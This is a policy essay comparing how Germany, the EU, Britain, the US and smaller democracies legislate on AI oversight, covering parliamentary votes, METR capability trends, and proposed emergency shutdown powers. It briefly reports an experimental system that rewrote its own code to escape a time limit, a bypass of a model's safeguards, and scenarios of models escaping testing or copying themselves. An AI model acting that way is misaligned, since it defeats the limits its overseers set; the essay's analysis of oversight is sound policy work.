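Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. Germany missed the deadline because the collapse of its government and an early election had delayed the work by several months. According to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), the new cabinet of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) approved a bill on 11 February 2026. The bill made the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. It had little effect on frontier AI because the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

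The first debate, on 20 March, lasted an hour and also covered two motions from the Left Party. The opening speeches in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 66. Sitzung* (2026) show what each party worried about. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, described a Munich entrepreneur whose first customer was American because the rules in the United States were simpler. Robin Jünger, of the far-right AfD, criticised the new supervisors' cost of nearly €50 million a year. Carolin Wagner, a Social Democrat, spoke about sexual deepfakes, and Brantner spoke about the power of American technology billionaires. For the Left, Sonja Lemke criticised police surveillance, biased welfare decisions and the low pay of data workers in Kenya.

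These problems are real and most already harm people, but extreme risk was hardly discussed. Wildberger came closest when he said AI reasons, plans and acts, though he did so to argue that Germany should build its own systems.

Three days later the digital committee heard ten experts. They included representatives of Bitkom, the consumer federation, an association of AI companies and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and the heads of three federal authorities. The committee voted on the bill and several related proposals on 10 June. The table draws on the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) and on reports of the same name about the Green motion and the Left motion.

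| Proposal | CDU/CSU and SPD | Greens | Left | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill, as amended | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Coalition's amendments | For | Abstained | For | Against |
| Coalition's resolution | For | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| Greens' resolution | Against | For | For | Against |
| Greens' motion of October 2025 | Against | For | Abstained | Against |
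| Left's motion on social risks | Against | For | For | Against |

The coalition won every vote, and no opposition party supported the bill itself. The Greens' motion, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025), had called for faster enforcement of the AI Act and a stronger supervisor. It also warned that AI agents created new risks for consumers and computer security. The coalition parties and the AfD opposed the motion in all seven committees that considered it.

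The coalition parties barely engaged with the motions. The CDU/CSU gave the same reply to both, thanking the government for its work on an EU amendment to the AI Act. That was an odd reply to *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), whose first demand was that ministers oppose the amendment. The SPD also gave a single reply, saying that the government's bill met the motions' main aims and that events in Brussels had made the motions outdated. The reports only summarise what members said, so the actual discussion may have been better.

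Two points in the Greens' 21-point resolution might have brought distant dangers to the Bundestag's attention. One would have required the government to report every year on new technical developments and the rules they might require. The other would have created an independent advisory council on AI with its own staff and budget. As a weaker substitute, the coalition offered to have the digital committee discuss the law every six months with people from business, government, research and civil society.

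### Whether this is consensus politics

These votes look much more like government against opposition than consensus politics. The coalition held 328 of the 630 seats after the 2025 election, only twelve more than it needed. Its two parties had to agree with each other but did not need to persuade anyone else. In Switzerland, by contrast, all the large parties govern together.

The opposition was also too divided to use its procedural rights. It takes 158 members to force the Bundestag to set up an Enquete commission like the one that studied AI from 2018 to 2020. The Greens and the Left together had 149, so they would have needed help from the AfD, which regarded the Greens' motion as a ploy to create more advisory boards for campaigners.

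There was some compromise both within the coalition and outside it. After the hearing, the governing parties amended their own ministers' bill to add a committee to coordinate federal and state authorities, and a first review of the new arrangements within eighteen months. The Left would not support the bill itself, but voted for these changes because the reviews would consult civil society.

The upper house, which represents the states, had less influence over the AI law than over nuclear power. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) records that the law passed by a vote on 11 June. The Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026) indicates that one of the upper house's committees then wanted to send it to mediation. But the law is dated 22 July, twelve days after the upper house was due to consider it. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz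 zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentions no consent from the upper house, so the Bundestag could have overruled an objection.

### Frontier AI reaches the Bundestag

German legislators paid more attention to advanced AI in the autumn. On 25 September the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the Greens' request, and speakers from several parties thanked them for it, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) adds that members of different parties wanted both greater safety and less dependence on foreign AI. This courtesy was a change from June, but the debate ended without a decision.

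In October the research committee listed an expert session on the safety of AI in the age of agents, the Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026). The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that ministers, answering a question about AI safety later that month, saw a need for more research, were improving their ability to evaluate advanced models independently, and supported common safety standards. Britain's position was similar, but it had already been testing models for three years.

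On 13 November the Greens brought a motion specifically about the most capable AI systems. Its title calls for effective limits on the risks of powerful AI (Hausding 2026, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*). The Bundestag set aside thirty minutes to debate it before sending it to committee. In June it had allowed an hour to debate an AfD motion to make Germany a world leader in AI (Hausding 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*). The Greens also want a bigger AI industry, and in July *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues 2026) had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's AI economy.

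The subject had come up before in the Bundestag's printed papers, though not always accurately. One paper mentions an experimental system that rewrote its own code to get around a time limit. A passage in these papers suggests that the AI Act typically treats such systems as high-risk, or even bans them if they allow uncontrolled autonomy. The act's list of banned practices includes no such ban. A legislator who relied on the passage could conclude that the EU had already dealt with the problem. The Bundestag's technology assessment office, which is now studying AI agents, could correct this sort of error.

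### What industry and the unions wanted

The most urgent German warning came from Bitkom, an industry association. Its July 2026 paper *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* called on the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Bitkom thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It listed loss of control and the development of weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, and complained that German politicians had hardly discussed the possibility.

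Bitkom's remedies were mostly commercial. Five of its six demands were for easier construction of data centres, more venture capital, looser rules on data, more public spending on AI, and more skilled workers. It calculated that the government planned to spend just over €1 billion on civilian AI in 2027, out of a budget of more than €555 billion. The sixth demand was for greater expertise within the state, and Bitkom proposed no new safety duties for developers.

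Bitkom has an interest in this, since its members include nearly all the large international technology companies as well as German firms. But it also had a recent reason to worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company temporarily switched both off. A country has little influence over such decisions unless it has advanced models of its own, or at least people able to assess other countries' models.

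The sixth demand was the most relevant to safety. Bitkom (2026) had reported on 9 June that Germany's National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, had decided to create an AI security institute. In July Bitkom asked for at least €100 million to set up the institute and €75 million a year to run it, with the British institute as the model. The industry was asking the state to examine its products, so it was not simply trying to avoid scrutiny, but a testing institute with no power over developers would suit companies better than a regulator.

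Unions and employers focused on the workplace. Since 2021, German works councils, which represent a firm's employees, have been able to call in an outside expert when their employer introduces AI. The European Trade Union Confederation, to which German unions belong, wants an EU law on software that manages workers. BusinessEurope, the employers' counterpart, thinks existing law is enough. Neither position would do much to prevent people from losing control of a frontier model.

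Germany's AI law showed little sign of concertation. None of the ten experts at the March hearing represented a union or employers' federation. The law requires the government to consult unions and employers only in a review three years later, alongside consumer groups and campaigners. Bitkom issued papers and press statements, much as an American lobby would, and welcomed the choice of supervisor in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). On this evidence, Germany has not yet extended its corporatist institutions to the dangers of advanced AI.

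### Postponing the high-risk duties

Industry had more success in Brussels. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The bodies writing the technical standards were behind schedule, so firms would have had to meet the high-risk duties without knowing exactly what counted as compliance. In November the Commission proposed an amendment as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the EU's *Verordnung 2026 1744* (2026).

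The table shows the main changes. The original dates come from the Commission's explanation, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed, and the new ones from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
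| Ban on apps that create fake nude images | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |

Lemke and her colleagues had objected that nobody can postpone the dangers of systems already in use. The delay also affected workers, because employers' duty to tell them before using a high-risk system on them will now start in December 2027. German machine builders gained because the amendment also moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission has until August 2028 to write safety requirements for it under separate machinery law.

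The amendment became law in about eight months, while the AI Act had taken more than three years. Both needed the same majorities, so the number of veto players cannot explain the difference. An amendment is simpler than a new law, and the timetable also put pressure on everyone. Without an agreement, the first high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, before the standards were finished. The amendment took effect six days before that date. By 2026 most of the veto players no longer wanted the existing timetable, so they did not protect it.

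The amendment left the duties on frontier developers in place. They were already in force, and the largest companies had organised their safety work around them. Perhaps more importantly, they apply to a few very large companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules would have affected thousands of European firms that could complain to their own governments.

### Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland

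The most prominent measures in three smaller coalition democracies have dealt mainly with risks other than catastrophe. Coalition politics can move quickly, as in Denmark, where parliament passed a law naming the country's AI supervisors in May 2025, three months before the EU's deadline and more than a year before Germany. That law, too, dealt with enforcement and added no precautions against catastrophe.

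Danish legislators have more control over EU policy than most. Before important votes in the Council, ministers must present their negotiating position to the parliament's European Affairs Committee, and they cannot pursue it if a majority objects. The German government must consider any opinion the Bundestag gives, but has more freedom to depart from it. A Danish party that worried about frontier AI could therefore try to change Denmark's vote on EU rules for developers.

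A childcare benefits scandal shaped the debate in the Netherlands. The tax authority, using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over this in 2021. The country then created a public register of government algorithms, and the data protection authority began publishing regular reports on their risks. These are sensible responses to discrimination by public bodies, but they also show how past harm can set the agenda for years in a way that harm from future systems cannot.

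Switzerland is outside the EU and could write its own rules. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to amend existing laws where necessary rather than pass a general AI law. It planned to have a bill ready by the end of 2026 for consultation with cantons, parties and business associations. This process is normal for the Swiss consensus model, but several generations of frontier models will have appeared before the bill becomes law.

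Swiss public institutions also built a large language model, Apertus, and published it in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The project gave Switzerland valuable expertise, but it also shows how far a small country is from the technology that worries the British committees.

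### A fair comparison with Britain

Comparing the Bundestag directly with the House of Commons would be misleading. The UK Parliament can pass any AI law it likes, whereas the Bundestag cannot change the duties of general-purpose model developers, which EU law already sets and the European Commission enforces. German legislators may have discussed frontier AI less because they could do less about it, so this difference is weak evidence that coalition politics makes legislators neglect extreme risk.

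Germany remained free to build its own expertise, but Britain did better at this. Britain already had its testing institute when Germany's ministers decided to create one in June 2026. No EU rule or coalition partner is known to have prevented Germany from starting earlier. Britain also had select committees that questioned developers in public about their most advanced systems.

The EU did better than Britain on binding rules. Including many governments and parties in the decision caused some delay and weakened the text, but frontier developers now have legal duties under EU law that they do not have under British law. But German consensus politics does not deserve the credit. If Germany had decided alone, it would probably have adopted a code of conduct without initial penalties, because its coalition asked for one in 2023.

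## Which institutional features could work for AI oversight

No country is likely to change its electoral system just to regulate AI better. But both consensus and majoritarian parliaments can give experts access to AI models, require ministers to respond to advice, or decide in advance who may stop a dangerous system. Governments have used most of these features for other technologies, though none has combined them all for frontier AI. Any judgement about how they would work for frontier AI therefore relies partly on experience with nuclear reactors, embryo research and carbon budgets.

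### What oversight needs

The British, American and European experience suggests six requirements.

| Requirement | Why frontier AI makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Speed | Developers release stronger models every few months |
| Access to private models | The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing or development |
| Technical skill | Companies employ many of the people who understand the models best |
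| Lasting rules | The danger may outlast several governments |
| Legitimacy | Experts cannot settle how much risk the public should accept |
| Reach over foreign firms | Most leading developers are American or Chinese |

Some of these features conflict, since quick decisions are often easy to reverse and wide consultation takes months. Parliaments can ease the conflict by taking time to agree on who may act and what evidence they need, and then letting that person act at once.

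### How quickly advice goes out of date

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, then over a study lasting t months they would grow by a factor of

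2^(t/3.6)

| Procedure | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year commission | 24 months | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| Citizens' assembly | 9 months | 2.5 | Just under 6-fold |
| California's expert report, 2026 | 2 months | 0.6 | About 1.5-fold |
| British committee inquiry, 2026 | 36 days | 0.3 | About 1.3-fold |

The British figure is the time between the first hearing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October and its report on 18 November. The committee reported this quickly partly because it concentrated on domestic measures and left a global convention on AI safety for a later stage of the inquiry.

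The calculation shows that a two-year study of what models can do would describe systems far weaker than those in use by the time it was published. The danger would not necessarily have grown a hundredfold, because METR's tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check, and progress on other tasks is less even. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the results useful.

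Performance in ordinary work may also be much lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own offices. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap would not affect the calculation if both horizons grew at the same rate, but Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figure has been growing more slowly.

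Small errors in the doubling time also matter over two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. Yet a 10 percent error would turn 100-fold growth into anything from 67-fold to 170-fold. The pace could also change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post from early 2026, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, a pace that would give only ninefold growth over two years. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate still amounts to tenfold a year.

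An assessment of the latest AI models may be out of date within weeks, but a recommendation about who may order a shutdown could last for decades, as the 14-day limit on embryo research did. Slow procedures are therefore better suited to deciding powers and principles, while a permanent body of experts is better suited to assessing particular models.

### Cross-party control of the advice agenda

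Ministers who choose what their advisers study can avoid awkward subjects. Cross-party control, as in Germany's technology assessment office, makes that harder, but it does not ensure that anyone will propose studying a distant danger. The Bundestag's AI commission of 2018–20 had cross-party backing but assigned no project group to study loss of control over AI.

A shared programme would probably work better if each sizeable party could also order one study per parliamentary term without the others' consent. This right would be most useful to the main opposition in a majoritarian parliament, which gains from finding what ministers have missed. In a consensus parliament, it would help small parties outside the coalition, such as Germany's Greens and Left, which together have slightly too few seats to force an inquiry. Parties might waste their studies on embarrassing one another before an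 election. The limit of one study each would reduce that harm, but the majority could still cut the office's budget if it disliked the results.

### An expert body with legal access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill to test frontier models but depends on companies for access. California is considering requiring such tests by law. In September 2026 its governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review with advice from Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations. The state would set minimum standards, and independent experts would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Testing only finished models would have missed that summer's incidents.

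California had already passed one law on independent organisations that verify AI safety and another creating a register of AI auditors. The new recommendations are not law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

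Private auditors can expand faster than a government agency and pay higher salaries. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient to keep the contract, as accountants sometimes do with the firms they audit. A public body avoids that problem and can see secret intelligence, though companies can hire away its staff. Private auditors could reasonably handle routine checks, with a public institute evaluating the most dangerous capabilities.

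In Britain, a short act of Parliament could give the institute a right of access. Ministers would still control its budget, so it should probably report to both ministers and a parliamentary committee. Germany's planned institute would need to work with the European Commission or, like its British counterpart, rely on voluntary access. Even a legal right of access can fail if a foreign developer chooses to leave the market instead.

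### A duty to answer advice

British ministers have two months to answer a report such as the one from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. At METR's pace, time horizons would grow by almost half in that time. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, set a shorter deadline in a letter of 4 September 2026, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She gave the AI minister two weeks to say, among other things, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and said she intended to publish his response.

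A statute could require ministers to reply to an expert body's advice, which a letter cannot do. It might give them two months to answer ordinary advice and two weeks to answer a warning that the body marks as urgent. The experts would then be tempted to mark too much as urgent, so they should have to publish their reasons for each urgent marking.

A deadline alone would allow ministers to give an empty reply. They could also be required to say which recommendations they accept, when they will act and, as with the Climate Change Committee's carbon budgets, why they reject the rest. One-party governments can agree on an answer easily, but their majority protects them if the answer is bad. Coalition partners may agree only on something vague, although a partner that takes the warning seriously can press for more. In either system, a late or empty answer could automatically trigger a debate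 in the chamber.

### Powers to halt a model, agreed in advance

In June 2026, the US government used export controls, a power meant for another purpose, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls later that month. It had acted quickly, but no law set out when a model was dangerous enough to stop.

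Improvised powers can also fail in court. Days after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government had the country's seven oldest reactors shut down for three months. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order for the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the operator a hearing.

Several Americans proposed powers designed specifically for AI oversight in the second half of 2026. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey a shutdown order. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Anthropic reportedly gave legislators its own draft in October (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). California's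 recommendations followed in November, and a day later the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
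| Senate draft | Federal government | If the model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal government | Imminent, catastrophic risk |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" |

Johnson (2026) describes the condition for California's power in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom vetoed a bill containing the idea in 2024. If the Senate draft passed in its September form, it might override California's power before the state had used it.

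All five proposals depend on someone judging what counts as an emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. Lieu and Moran would leave many of these details to the federal cybersecurity agency. That would make the rules easier to update, but developers would lobby the agency while it wrote them.

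A narrow trigger that requires officials to prove a catastrophe is imminent may come too late, because an escaped system may already have copied itself to other computers. Legislators could instead list events that an inspector can observe, such as a model leaving its test environment, a developer refusing access, or a failed shutdown drill. Any of these might justify suspending a model for a few days, while a longer suspension would require stronger evidence. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, adds that companies need to test their shutdown procedures and find out what else would stop working. For example, a hospital that relies on a model needs a substitute ready in case the model is suspended.

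Parliament could approve the order afterwards. Britain already does this under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations that lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. An AI law could let the head of the expert body or a minister suspend a model immediately. The suspension would end after two weeks unless legislators extended it.

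In a majoritarian system, a government with a secure majority would usually win that vote, so the courts and the published evidence would have to be the main checks on it. The greater risk may be that ministers never use the power because they fear losing investment, and this is a reason to let the expert body start the process. Agreeing in advance is more valuable in a coalition, given the mistrust between partners that Andersson and Lindvall describe. If the parties have already agreed on the trigger, they have less to bargain over when it occurs.

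The British government has rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available or under development elsewhere. This objection is strong for models that anyone can download and for experiments inside an American laboratory, but weaker for a model that runs in a British data centre or helps to control the British electricity grid. If several countries agreed to pause a dangerous system, each would also need a legal power to carry out its part.

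### Review clauses and expiry clauses

A review clause requires a government to re-examine a law by a fixed date. An expiry clause (or sunset clause) ends the law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Either could help make regulation flexible enough to keep pace with technology, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for.

Expiry clauses, however, reverse the protection that veto players normally give existing rules. To keep an expiring safety rule, its supporters need every veto player to agree, so one coalition partner or second chamber can end it by doing nothing. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. New Zealand's ban on releasing genetically modified organisms also ended on its expiry date, after the Greens had lost their leverage over the government.

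Expiry clauses suit emergency orders and permissions better than safety duties. If a developer's licence to use a model expired after a year, the developer would have to show that the model was still safe, whereas if its duty to report incidents expired, the public would have to win the argument for reporting again. The choice of which rules expire matters most in consensus systems, where renewal needs more people's consent. A majoritarian government can keep or repeal a rule whether or not it has an expiry date, though the date at least forces a debate.

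Fixed review dates are also poorly suited to AI because it advances so quickly. Germany's AI law requires a first review within eighteen months, enough time for METR's time horizon to double five times, a 32-fold increase. Legislators could add reviews triggered by a serious incident or by a model reaching a certain score on a dangerous task. They could also let the regulator tighten technical thresholds immediately but require a parliamentary vote to loosen them. Reviews give industry a chance to weaken the rules, as the EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI shows, so an independent body should publish the evidence before negotiations begin.

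### A permanent citizens' panel

A citizens' assembly spends much of its time recruiting members and teaching them the subject. A permanent panel on AI could do most of this once and then answer narrow questions over a weekend or two. German-speaking Belgium has shown that a parliament can give a permanent role to residents chosen by lot, but its permanent citizens' council sets up a new assembly for each subject, so it saves less time.

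The most useful questions for a panel would be about acceptable risk. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll from September 2026 in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Poll respondents answer without having questioned any developers. A panel could show whether people who have done so still want a pause, and what evidence would persuade them to end it.

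Finland has tried a larger and less demanding method. Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent* describes an online discussion held in autumn 2025. The organisers posted invitations to 10,000 randomly selected people, and nearly 6,500 people took part. The organisers then turned the results into rules for training the language models that public services use. The discussion covered everyday services, not catastrophic risk, but it shows that a government could quickly consult far more people than a panel can hold.

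A permanent panel could raise a danger that both main parties in a majoritarian system prefer to ignore, or criticise a bargain that all the large parties in a consensus system have made. Members who stay too long may become insiders, so their terms should be short and overlap. Secrecy is harder to manage because developers would object to showing their security weaknesses to dozens of residents. Britain's genetic engineering committee had trouble persuading even its union members to sign confidentiality declarations. The panel might have to rely on summaries from the expert body, which would give that body considerable influence over the panel's conclusions.

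### Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are serving legislators from across the parties, and it seldom handles bills. Its main task is to respond to the report on society's long-term choices that the government submits each electoral period (Committee for the Future, 2021). This process requires ministers to set out a view of the distant future and gives legislators from other parties a regular chance to dispute it.

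The committee also studies technology. For *Societal transformations 2026*, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI to help identify a hundred technologies that might transform society by 2045, and sorted them into twelve groups. Other committees also comment on the government's report. The Parliament of Finland (2026) published an opinion from its employment and equality committee, which had heard from youth organisations and received written statements from the three main union confederations and an association of entrepreneurs. The procedure brings long-term questions to people who normally negotiate current wages.

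This suits Finnish politics because governments there are broad coalitions, and some of the legislators who take part will probably belong to the next government. For frontier AI, though, one government report per four-year term is too infrequent, and a survey of a hundred technologies can't cover in much depth how any one of them might fail. A committee can warn a minister, but it has little to bargain with if it seldom handles bills.

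A British version could include both MPs and peers. The Lords have already debated superintelligence, and peers keep their seats after an election, so the committee would not lose all its experience. To be useful on AI, the committee would need some of a select committee's powers, especially the power to call developers as witnesses. It would also need the right to bring an urgent warning to the floor of either House.

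### Bargaining with a few foreign companies

Concertation worked best in the climate cases where associations could speak for thousands of domestic firms and governments could compensate the losers. Ariadne found few permanent climate institutions designed for compensation. Germany used a temporary coal commission, and Australia later created an authority to support affected communities. In a coal region, a government can retrain miners and pay for a new railway. A frontier developer that has to delay a model mainly loses its lead over competitors, which is hard to price. Most of the loss falls on investors abroad, whom few voters would want to compensate.

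No association can commit the leading developers to a deal either. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice did not stop its competitors from signing, but companies racing each other have reason to worry about any rival that does not sign.

With so few companies, regulators meet the same people repeatedly and may come to share their assumptions. They may also hope to work for these companies. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, after taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Onwurah does not accuse Clifford of misusing his position, but the case shows how easily one person can hold important roles in both the public sector and the AI industry.

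Companies also try to shape the rules directly. Anthropic's reported draft would restrict the government's power over products like its own, and critics said it would let technology firms decide how many deaths were acceptable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in urging senators to let the government, not companies, set safety standards.

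Supporters of bargaining have some good replies. Companies hold information that regulators need, and officials who refuse to talk to them will write worse rules. The small number of firms might even make a deal easier, since agreements with half a dozen of them could cover most frontier development outside China. A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind may welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. Compensation could also go to groups other than developers, such as hospitals and small firms that lose a service when a regulator suspends a model.

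These replies make a stronger case for bargaining over how to meet a safety duty than over whether to have one. The EU set duties in its AI Act, then negotiated how to meet them through a code of practice. In Britain, companies cooperate voluntarily and can withdraw, so each has something close to a veto over its own oversight. Publishing the minutes, giving critics a seat and making officials wait before joining a developer would reduce the risk of capture in either system but not remove it.

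Bargaining power over AI companies also depends on market size. A company may accept inspection to keep its EU customers, but could more easily leave a country the size of Switzerland. Even small democracies that negotiate well with domestic employers would probably get more from AI companies by bargaining jointly with other countries.
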